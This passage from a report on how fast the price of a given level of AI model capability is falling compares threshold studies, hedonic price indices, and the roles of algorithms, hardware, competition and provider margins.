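The hedonic result of 50% describes the price list as a whole. It falls between the other two results because C is only one of three models on sale in December, and B still costs $9.50 for the same capability. A buyer who needs level 2 saves 90% by switching to C but only 5% by staying with B.

The tenfold fall also depends on C using no more tokens than B and on its test score reflecting its real capability. If C needs four times as many tokens as B to do the same task, the cost of the task falls only 2.5-fold. If C's real capability is 1.5 and it scored higher because test questions had leaked into its training data, then B is still the cheapest model at level 2 and the price fell by 5%.

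The studies report price declines in different units. A fall of *q* each quarter divides the price by 1/(1 − *q*)⁴ over a year, and a log rate of decline of *r* a year divides it by e^r. A quarterly fall of 47% therefore divides the price by about 13 over a year, and a log rate of 0.51 divides it by about 1.7, a fall of 40%. The six-month factor is the square root of the annual factor.

### The cheapest model that reaches a given score

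In 2024, Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that the cost of a given level of model performance fell about tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026). In March 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied the threshold method to six benchmarks. They used an older model's score as the threshold, listed each new cheapest model that matched it, and fitted a trend line to the prices. The price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the threshold.

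Their data on the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, are an example of such a series. Each price is a weighted average of the input and output prices, with input weighted three to one.

| Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | $15.00 |
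| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4 March 2024 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 May 2024 | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | 13 December 2024 | $0.12 |

From the first row to the last, the price fell about 310-fold in 640 days, or roughly 26-fold a year. Epoch AI's published rate is 40-fold a year because its trend line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. The price also fell unevenly, which the trend line doesn't show. It dropped twelvefold with Claude 3 Haiku, one week after Mistral Large, but barely changed with Phi 4. The date in the Gemini row is too early, because 1.5 Flash didn't cost $0.13 until Google's later price cuts.

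The 900-fold figure appears to be the rate for matching GPT-4o on the same test. That price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, or about 63-fold, and the annual figure is an extrapolation of that pace to a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls came from the most recent year of data and might not continue. In Epoch AI's longest series, the price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from $60 in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is about tenfold a year, which is closer to Appenzeller's estimate.

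#### Pricing the whole test

Gundlach and colleagues, who found that running the best models was getting more expensive, used the same costs per benchmark run to track the price of reaching a given score. Their main sample includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. They then regressed the log of cost on score and date, so their method combines elements of a threshold study and a hedonic index.

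On this measure, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimate is most reliable for GPQA Diamond, with 138 prices for 93 models, and least reliable for SWE-bench Verified, with 21 prices for 19 models. When all models are included, the decline is smaller by almost a factor of two. The researchers think this is because many developers aim for speed or other abilities rather than low cost on these tests.

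Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimate is lower than most of Epoch AI's. They accounted for the number of tokens used, left out the early period when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The first reason may matter less for the older data. In a note quoted by the blog Simian Words, Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the cost of a full evaluation and found similar declines. In the trend with the largest gap, the price fell 400-fold a year per token and 200-fold per evaluation. But Epoch AI's data end in early 2025, before most of the growth in reasoning.

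The measured rate of decline also depends on the test. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier study by Erol and colleagues (2025) in which costs fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and by a factor of 3.2 on another.

#### The cost frontier

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI written with Emberson, extended the threshold method. A model's cost and score both depend on how long it reasons, so the researchers drew a curve for each model showing its score at each level of spending, as the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026) explains. Overlaying the curves gives the lowest cost of reaching each score on each date. This allows a direct comparison between a large model at low effort and a small model at high effort.

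Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of achieving a given score has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Coarser evidence in the paper suggests a similar pace back to November 2021.

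The more useful result for planning is that the cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time. When a model first reaches a score, that cost is falling by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. After six months, a $100 job would cost about $12 at the first rate and about $46 at the second. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

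Their best-known example contains an error. In their account, OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025, o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score just under 18 months later for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. But Epoch AI's own model table dates o3 to 16 April 2025, and the January date matches o3-mini, a smaller model. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeated the example with the January date.

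If the 30 cents was o3-mini's cost, only the name is wrong, and the cost fell about 80-fold a year. If it was o3's cost, the fall took about fifteen months and the rate is closer to 170-fold a year. The example is therefore a poor guide to the exact rate, though it probably has little effect on an average of dozens of models.

The $0.0004 figure probably reflects a price cut to Luna. At the launch price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys 67 tokens, if none of it is spent on the question's input tokens. At $1.20, the price from 30 July 2026, it buys about 330. If Roodman and Bye used the lower price, a fivefold cut in the price of an existing model accounts for part of the 725-fold fall.

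CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* found a faster decline using Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task. It estimated that a given level of intelligence cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as it had a year earlier. The post appeared less than three weeks after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, so a comparison ending then may show an unusually large fall.

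### The price list as a whole

The threshold studies track the cheapest way to reach a given score, so they reveal little about the other models on sale. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) makes this point about Roodman's report, which does not measure average prices.

Zhu built a hedonic index that covers the wider market. The data include 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages, and 4,605 benchmark scores. Zhu used item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, to combine the scores into one capability number per model. The final regressions use the 500 models that have both a price and a capability estimate. Zhu repeated the regression in overlapping 13-month windows because the premium for a more capable model changed over time.

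From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year (a log rate of 0.51), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. A matched-model index of the same market fell 7% a year (a log rate of 0.07).

The sum from the invented market shows where the difference comes from. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, and their rising capability was worth a fall of 0.58:

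0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51.

The average model on the list therefore became slightly dearer. Prices at constant capability fell only because the models on sale became more capable.

In a study of how quickly models lose revenue share, Zhang and colleagues found a faster price decline on the OpenRouter marketplace. Their hedonic price index fell by 71% a year from February 2024 to October 2026, a rate that halves prices in under seven months. The index holds constant a model's capability, speed, context window (how much text it can take in at once), whether it is a reasoning model and whether it has open weights. It gives more weight to models that process more tokens.

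The matched-model index fell by 14% a year when every version counted equally, but rose by about 11% a year when versions were weighted by tokens. Two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had launched at promotional prices that later went up. The average price customers paid fell by 17% a year. Results for the same marketplace therefore range from an 11% rise to a 71% fall, depending on how price is measured.

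An older OECD index fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, according to Zhu. That is a fall of 58% a year. The index covers more kinds of AI than text and code.

### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the main estimates in the same units. The last two columns show the number by which the price divides.

| Study | What it follows | Period | Annual fall | Factor per year | Factor per six months |
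|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Cheapest equivalent model | Published 2024 | 90% | 10 | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI (Cottier and colleagues) | Cheapest model at a score, per token | 2021 to early 2025 | 89–99.9% | 9–900 | 3–30 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Efficient models, per benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80–90% | 5–10 | 2.2–3.2 |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 2023 to mid-2026 | 92% | 13 | 3.6 |
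| CatalystNeuro | Price of a capability level, per task | Year to August 2026 | 97% | 30 | 5.5 |
| OECD | Quality-adjusted index | March 2023 to January 2025 | 58% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hedonic index weighted by tokens | February 2024 to October 2026 | 71% | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Zhu | Unweighted hedonic index, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Zhu | Matched models, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% | 1.07 | 1.04 |

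The threshold studies all show prices falling at least fivefold a year in their main results, while the indices of the wider market show a fall of less than fourfold. Most of the gap comes from the difference in methods, as in the invented market. A threshold series drops to the price of a cheap new model on the day it is released, whereas a hedonic index also includes older models that still cost more for the same capability.

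#### Weighting by use

The two hedonic indices also differ from each other. Zhang and colleagues' data start almost a year before the main part of Zhu's, but that doesn't seem to explain why their index falls faster. When Zhu ran a single regression from February 2024 to July 2026, the decline was slower, at 21–23% a year, and the interval included zero.

Weighting is a more likely reason. In an unweighted index, a model that nobody uses counts as much as the most popular one. Zhu had usage data for 56 models in 2025. Their prices at constant capability fell about 7-fold a year unweighted and 21-fold when weighted by tokens, apparently because buyers had moved towards models that offered more for the money. The exact rates are uncertain because the group is small and covers one year, but they show that Zhu's data can also produce a fall as fast as Roodman's. Zhang and colleagues also held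 speed and context length constant and included the price cuts of late summer 2026, both of which could have made their decline steeper.

#### The level and its age

The price of a capability level usually falls faster when it starts high. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's 2025 thresholds show a similar pattern. The slowdown with age that Roodman describes could explain it. The first model to reach a new score is often an expensive flagship, and small models match it within months, which leaves less room for further price cuts.

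This also helps explain why Zhu found a much slower fall in prices than Roodman. Zhu tracked the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025, which is close to a threshold study, and found that it fell only 37% a year. Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell 57% a year, or 2.3-fold, still well below Roodman's 13-fold. A level that half of all models had passed in January 2025 was no longer new, and cheap models already reached it. Zhu's figures are also per token, so they exclude any saving from models that need fewer tokens to reach the same score.

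#### Tokens and tasks

Zhu's results per completed task seem to contradict Roodman's directly. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests and did not establish a decline. The three versions of this index differed even in the direction of change. The interval for the main version is too wide to rule out much, running from a 4.3-fold annual fall to a 1.9-fold rise.

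Those data can't test Roodman's result because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on his cost frontier between April 2025 and July 2026. If each model is counted once for every month it was on the frontier, they cover 54 of 578 cases, or 9%. The threshold method needs data on the cheapest model that reaches the threshold. In the invented market, an analyst with no data on C would find that the price of level 2 fell by 5% instead of tenfold.

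The token counts are also a problem, because Artificial Analysis measured them only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied each model's count to its earlier months. A fixed count can't show whether a model's token use changed, or how much money is saved by giving the same model a smaller budget, which is one of the routes Roodman considers. Zhu withdrew a per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version, for lack of evidence, and the November version leaves open whether completed tasks became cheaper.

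Even an accurate cost per benchmark question may be a poor guide to the cost of real work. 虎嗅网 points out that a test question has clear inputs and an agreed answer, while work at a company requires background knowledge and someone to check the result. If the cost of providing that knowledge and checking results falls more slowly than the cost of using the model, the total cost of finished work will also fall more slowly.

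#### Contaminated benchmarks

If contamination inflates the scores of newer models, the price of a fixed level of capability appears to fall faster than it really does. Zhu tested for this on the ten benchmarks that link old models to new ones. Nine had enough data, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between models from different years.

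Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated rate at which prices fell. The main estimate dropped from 40% to 29% a year, a change within the margin of error. In a version that treats each capability estimate as exact, the rate dropped from 59% to 32%, a change too large to attribute to chance.

A price index can change even when the ranking of models does not, because it also depends on the distances between them. If three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 and the third moves down to 2.2, their order stays the same, but most of the improvement from the second to the third disappears, along with most of the fall in the price of capability.

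Threshold studies have a related weakness because they measure capability by benchmark scores. Denain of Epoch AI suspected that this might partly explain a price fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, and they are often the cheapest models that reach a given score. Someone who switches to one because of its score may find that it does not fully replace the old model.

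### A fall that arrives with new models

In both the hedonic and threshold studies, prices at constant capability fall mostly when new models go on sale. In Zhu's index, two of the eighteen monthly changes account for half of the total decline, and a third change accounts for another 14%.

| Month | Fall in the index | Share of the total decline | Main new models | Part of the fall that disappears without new releases |
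|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 21% | 29% | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini | 100% |
| February 2025 | 14% | 20% | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini | 57% |
| May 2025 | 10% | 14% | GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini | 86% |

In each of these months, the models already on sale moved the log index by no more than 0.002. New models sometimes enter the index a month late because Zhu's prices come from monthly web archives. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but its small versions enter the index in September. In February, eight of the fifteen entrants were older models that first appeared in the archive that month, so new releases account for less of that month's fall.

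Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on OpenRouter. List prices changed in only 3.5% of version-weeks (one version on sale for one week). When an important model's price changed, it was as likely to rise as to fall.

In Epoch AI's series for the price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, two of the eight price falls were cuts to models already on sale, including OpenAI's 2022 cut to GPT-3 from $60 to $20 per million tokens. On a log scale, these two cuts contributed 23% of the total fall, and new models contributed the rest.

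Five of the six models in the table behind the falls in Zhu's index were not flagships but small versions that cost far less than the best model of the time. The interval between flagship releases is therefore the wrong one to use for predicting prices at fixed capability. A customer waiting for a lower price needs to know when a small model will match the flagship they use now. Companies sometimes launch small models and flagships together, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but Google released four Flash models in 2026 during a long gap in Pro releases.

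The size of each step depends on how often such models arrive. If the price of a given level falls 13-fold a year, and each suitable release brings an equal share of the fall, then a release every *g* months has to divide the price by

13^(g/12).

To reach the same price after a year, each suitable release has to cut the price 3.6-fold if releases come every six months, but only about 1.5-fold if they come every two months. With more frequent releases, customers get part of the saving sooner.

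### How steady the decline has been

Zhu's index fell by about 56% between January and December 2025. From January to July 2026 it rose by 5%, with an uncertainty interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. The 40% annual rate of decline is therefore an average of a steep fall in 2025 and seven flat months in 2026. The rate also depends on the start date, and leaving out the drop in February 2025 lowers it to 35%.

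The price cuts of 2026 began just as the period Zhu studied ended. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $2.25 to $0.45 per million tokens on 30 July, then released GPT-6 Luna at $0.20 on 22 September, a total fall of about 11-fold in under two months. These prices use Zhu's blend of three parts input to one part output. If GPT-6 Luna is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Luna, the price of GPT-5.6 Luna's level of capability fell at least as much. By 9 September, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) was treating cheaper tokens as a threat to the case for AI investment.

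Luna is also an exception to the rule that price declines come from new models. On a log scale, about two thirds of the drop came from the July price cut to a model already on sale. A matched-model index that ran through August would have included that part of the drop.

Zhu also collected prices for August 2026, and including them raises the annual decline from 40% to 52%. But Zhu switched from archived pages to live ones for that month, which changed almost every listing in the data. The median price change was zero for the 203 models with a price in both July and August. The higher rate may therefore come mostly from the change of source. The median also suggests that the first cuts affected a few models rather than the whole market.

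Zhang and colleagues' index runs to October, so it includes the cuts. But their 71% figure is an average over more than two and a half years, so it can't show how much of the fall came in the last three months.

New models do not always bring lower prices either. When Google launched Gemini 4 Hydrogen in autumn 2026 as the cheapest model in its family, Willison found that it was not much cheaper than the far larger ones. Google also raised prices in December and January, against the summer's trend.

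The fall in the lowest price of a given benchmark score is well established over several years. Studies using different tests and methods put it at 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023, a range that includes Sam Altman's tenfold figure. The fall over six months is much less dependable. Roodman's average rate implies a 3.6-fold saving, but his rates vary with the capability's age, implying savings from 2.2-fold for a two-year-old capability to 8.7-fold for a new one. These rates are also averages, and a buyer saves nothing until a cheaper model passes their own tests or their current supplier cuts its price.

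## Why inference gets cheaper and whether it can continue

A provider can cut prices because its model costs less to run or because it accepts a smaller margin. Engineers may keep lowering running costs for many years, but a provider can give up its margin only once. The outlook for prices therefore depends on which of these explains more of the fall so far.

The gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying the product. With a gross margin of *m*,

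price = cost of supply / (1 − *m*).

Suppose a million tokens cost $2 to supply and sell for $4, a margin of 50%. If the cost halves and the margin stays at 50%, the price falls to $2, and another halving of the cost would bring it to $1. If the provider gives up its whole margin instead, the price also falls to $2, but then it can't fall further until the cost does.

The cost of supplying one task is roughly

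tokens per task × computation per token × price of computation.

Better algorithms reduce the first two terms, and better hardware reduces the third.

### How algorithms save computation

A model's weights are numbers called parameters. For each token, the model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses for that token, and the chip has to fetch those parameters from memory. Cost therefore depends mainly on the number of active parameters, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explained in a 2025 post that preceded their paper on prices. Some techniques reduce the number of active parameters needed for a given quality, and others make each parameter cheaper to use.

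#### Fewer active parameters

A company can train a smaller model on more data. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, describe the loss of a model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens, as

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β).

Shrinking the model raises the first term of the loss formula, but training on more data can compensate by lowering the second. Suppose both exponents are 0.3 and the two terms start equal. A model half the size then needs 2.4 times the data to reach the same loss. Training takes about 20% more computation, but each token costs half as much at inference. A model a quarter of the size needs 11 times the data and 2.8 times the training computation. Below about a tenth of the original size, no amount of data is enough to match the original loss, so shrinking the model further requires a better training method.

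Distilling a large model into a small one also saves computation, but it lowers quality. Xiao and colleagues found that the usual methods of distillation and pruning (removing parts of a network) tend to reduce performance by more than the smaller size alone would explain. For example, a model shrunk tenfold might perform only as well as one fifteen times smaller than the original.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) counts this as an 18-fold saving in computation. That figure compares V3 with a model that uses all 671 billion parameters for every token, but such a model would probably perform better. If V3 only matches an ordinary model of 160 billion parameters, the saving in computation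 at equal quality is about fourfold. The provider also has to keep all 671 billion parameters in memory and send each token to the right experts, which makes these models inefficient to run on a small scale.

#### Cheaper use of each parameter

*Lower precision* means storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 16 bits, 37 billion parameters take up 74 gigabytes. At 8 bits they take up 37, so the chip has half as much data to fetch. Going to 4 bits halves the amount again, but as precision falls, rounding errors eventually make the answers worse.

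*Batching* means serving many customers with each pass through the model's weights. A chip that reads 3,700 gigabytes a second can read a 37-gigabyte model 100 times a second and give a single customer 100 tokens a second. The same passes could serve 50 customers at once, producing 5,000 tokens a second at almost a fiftieth of the cost per token. The gain stops growing when the chip runs out of arithmetic capacity or of memory for the customers' conversations. Larger batches also make each customer wait longer, which helps explain why providers charge less for work that isn't urgent.

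Processing a prompt is cheaper than generating an answer for a similar reason. The model can read many input tokens in a single pass but has to write its answer one token at a time. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) therefore attributes the higher price of output to physics rather than to how much profit providers choose to make.

*Speculative decoding* gets around part of this limit. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first mistake. If the large model accepts each of four drafted tokens with a probability of 0.8, one pass yields an average of

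(1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) = 3.4 tokens

instead of one. The total amount of arithmetic goes up, so the technique helps most when the chip has arithmetic capacity to spare.

*Caching* saves the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so the model doesn't have to start again from the beginning for each new token. For a 1,000-token answer to a 9,000-token prompt, this cuts the number of tokens processed from about 9.5 million to about 10,000. Developers have long relied on this saving, so it explains little of the recent fall in prices. Newer designs make the cache smaller. In the largest of the reference models that Xiao and colleagues trained, 24 attention heads (the parts that look back at earlier text) share 3 sets of stored results, which makes the cache an eighth of the size it would be if each head had its own set.

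*Shorter reasoning* lowers the cost of a task by using fewer tokens. If a model uses 2,000 reasoning tokens where its predecessor used 10,000, that part of the bill falls by 80% at the same price per token.

Multiplying these savings would overstate the total. Batching and speculative decoding, for example, both use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so a provider with full batches gains little from speculative decoding.

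### How fast algorithms improve

Closed models' prices include margins that outsiders can't see, so Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, assuming that competition between hosts keeps their prices close to cost. Among the efficient open models, the cost of reaching a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. The researchers divided both rates by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, and attributed the remaining declines of 3.2-fold (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3-fold a year to algorithms.

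A host's markup doesn't affect the estimated rate of decline if it stays at the same percentage of costs. The estimate is too high only if hosts' margins shrank over the period, or if some hosts began selling at a loss to win customers. Replying to a comment on the 2025 post, the researchers agreed that many hosts set prices for fast service, but hoped that using the cheapest host for each model would reduce the problem.

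The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the cost on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than their allowance for hardware, which would leave no algorithmic progress. On AIME, algorithmic progress was 1.9-fold a year after the hardware allowance. The threefold estimate therefore applies to the most efficient open models, and the typical open model improved much more slowly.

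The hardware adjustment is slightly uncertain. The factor of 1.43 assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year. But according to the title of the cited Epoch AI study, performance per dollar improves by around 30%, which gives a factor of only 1.3. With that figure, algorithms account for a 3.5-fold price drop on GPQA Diamond.

As supporting evidence, the paper cites a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on fixed hardware from 2023 to 2025. If that period is two full years, the gain is 1.8-fold a year, well below the paper's main estimate. The estimates in the 2025 post, however, range from threefold to 12-fold, depending on the method. Two- to fourfold a year is a reasonable range for the better models.

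Du attributes about 104% of the fall in cost to factors other than hardware and labels them software and architecture. But this share is a remainder, so it also includes changes in margins and anything else Du didn't measure. The price curves also fit the data poorly, explaining 19% of the variation among cheap models and 3% among flagships.

#### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues proposed a much faster rate in December 2024. They defined a model's density as

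density = effective parameters / actual parameters,

where the effective number is the size that a reference model would need to perform equally well. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Across 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly 12-fold a year. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral that was four months older.

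If cost were proportional to size, smaller models alone would make a given level of performance 12 times cheaper each year. Later prices fell more slowly, by 4.6-fold a year for efficient open models, even with hardware improvements included. Part of the difference may come from the law's reliance on five older benchmarks, whose questions are more likely to have leaked into training data. According to the law's own paper, the rate depends on the benchmarks chosen.

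The same paper reports that the inference cost of GPT-3.5-level models fell 266.7-fold in under two years. That ratio equals the $20 per million tokens OpenAI charged for the largest GPT-3 model after its 2022 price cut, divided by the $0.075 per million input tokens Google later charged for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The figure therefore probably compares two companies' list prices, which include their margins.

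### Hardware

At the two rates that fit the 30% figure, hardware improvements alone would make computation ten times cheaper in six to nine years. These improvements are a slow but fairly dependable part of the decline in inference prices.

Cheaper chips may take a long time to lower a provider's costs. Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). It therefore keeps paying older rates for a while after the market price falls or rises.

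In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. That was about half of its compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter, which Sacra puts at $9.9 billion. The premium suggests that chips were scarce for buyers who needed them quickly, but it is weak evidence about whether overall rental prices rose during the year, because short-term capacity can cost more even when prices are falling.

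### Margins and competition

OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be responding to each other when they cut prices in summer and autumn 2026. Woolf calls the cuts tit-for-tat and notes that the companies launched GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same day. Customers can also switch models easily, which makes it hard for a company to charge more than a rival with a similar product.

Open-weight models added to the pressure. In April, DeepSeek released V4 Flash at $0.14 for input, $0.28 for output and $0.0028 for cache reads, per million tokens. At those prices, the example coding session that costs $4.80 on Claude Opus 5.5 costs 8 cents. The same session would have cost $1.80 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at launch, and 36 cents after the July cut. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task.

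Business customers were also pushing back. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted one as saying that some open models "are as good without the price tag".

Competition had probably affected prices before. Du found a break in the price trend in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 went on sale at $0.14. The test picks the strongest break among many possible dates, so its significance level overstates the evidence. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of mid-scoring closed models dropped suddenly while that of open models did not, which suggests that closed developers cut their margins.

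Price cuts can also come from lower serving costs. In a statement that Woolf quotes, Anthropic attributed the lower price of Opus 5.5 to the model needing less computing power than Opus 5. It gave no figure, so how much of the cut came from lower costs rather than a smaller margin is unknown. Suppose Anthropic had a 50% margin on Opus 5 and a typical bill fell from $1.00 to $0.60, in line with the company's estimate. If the cost of serving it fell from $0.50 to $0.30, the margin stayed at 50%. If the cost fell only to $0.40, the margin shrank to a third.

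### The subsidy objection

Some analysts argue that low prices come more from investors' money than from efficiency. PitchBook says that the lowest prices are below the cost of serving the models and that private credit funds the gap. If so, prices would have to rise once investors wanted a return.

OpenAI's large losses in 2025 support this less than they seem to, because most of its spending did not go on serving customers. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports a net loss of about $38.5 billion, based on audited documents. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026) gives revenue of $13.07 billion and a loss of $21 billion, which is close to revenue minus spending. OpenAI's gross margin for the year was 42%, according to *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), so the direct cost of its sales was about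 $7.6 billion, less than a quarter of the $34 billion it spent.

Quarterly figures show how much of each dollar of revenue is spent on computing. The OpenAI row comes from 龙's *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, which cites The Information. The Anthropic rows come from the company's S-1, filed on 26 October 2026 before a planned public share sale, and from an amendment filed a week later. Parekh's *AI* (2026) gives the cost ratios for early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The first-quarter 2026 figures are the half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) minus the second-quarter figures.

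| Company and quarter | Revenue | What the cost covers | Cost | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Q1 2026 | $5.7 billion | Direct cost of sales, mainly inference | $3.5 billion | 61 cents |
| Anthropic, Q1 2025 | $0.4 billion | All compute and infrastructure | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | All compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | 72 cents |
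| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | All compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | 48 cents |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | All compute and infrastructure | $9.9 billion | 58 cents |

Sacra warns that Anthropic's ratio is not a gross margin, because the expense includes computing for purposes other than customer requests. If all of Anthropic's computing took 48 to 58 cents of each dollar of revenue in mid-2026, serving customers took less. Both companies therefore charge more, on average, than the computing cost of serving their customers.

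The exact margin is less clear. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), written before the filing, estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. The 85% in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* must exclude much of the computing expense, because that expense was 48% of revenue even in Anthropic's best quarter. Strauss and O'Reilly criticise the company for disclosing neither its token volumes nor its cost per token. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement since 2025 came from cheaper inference and how much from spreading the cost of research over more sales.

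A company with a healthy average margin can also lose money on some products. If GPT-5.6 Luna had OpenAI's average gross margin of 39% from early 2026, each dollar of sales cost 61 cents to supply. After the 80% price cut, OpenAI would collect 20 cents for the same work. Luna would avoid a loss only if its margin had been much higher than average or it had become much cheaper to run. 张 expected the July price cuts to reduce OpenAI's margin.

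Investors do pay for much of the research behind new models. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development in the first quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $9.3 billion. With the same costs and the same usage, it would have needed prices about 2.6 times as high to break even:

(5.7 + 9.3) / 5.7 = 2.6.

Anthropic is closer to covering its costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable, citing a cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half.

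### How the factors combine

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the effect of competition by comparing price declines for closed and open models. The table shows the result of a similar calculation, the rate for all efficient models divided by the rate for open ones.

| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Extra fall when closed models are included | 1.15 | 2.5 |
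| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The factors multiply to the total by construction, so the close match does not confirm the estimates. Any error in the hardware figure changes the algorithm figure by the same proportion. The third factor also covers more than competition, because closed developers may have private techniques that open ones lack.

Roodman's average of 13-fold a year comes from separate data and gives a better idea of what remains unexplained:

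3.2 × 1.43 × 2.8 = 13.

Algorithms and hardware account for about 60% of that fall on a log scale. The remaining factor of 2.8 must come from lower margins, private techniques, differences between the two datasets, and error. Lower margins alone are unlikely to explain it. To cut prices 2.8-fold a year for three years with constant costs, a provider would have to start with a gross margin of at least 95% and end at zero, yet OpenAI and Anthropic still have substantial margins.

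### What can continue and what can't

At a gross margin of 39%, OpenAI could cut its average price by a factor of 1.6 before selling at cost. Even if Anthropic used all its computing to serve customers, the second-quarter ratio implies that it could cut its price by a factor of 2.1. Either company could make its cut within a few months, but only once, and after that its prices can fall only as fast as its costs.

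| Assumption | Algorithms | Hardware | Fall per year | Fall per six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rates in *The Price of Progress* | 3.2 | 1.43 | 4.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Algorithms improve only as fast as energy efficiency did | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Algorithms stop improving | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |

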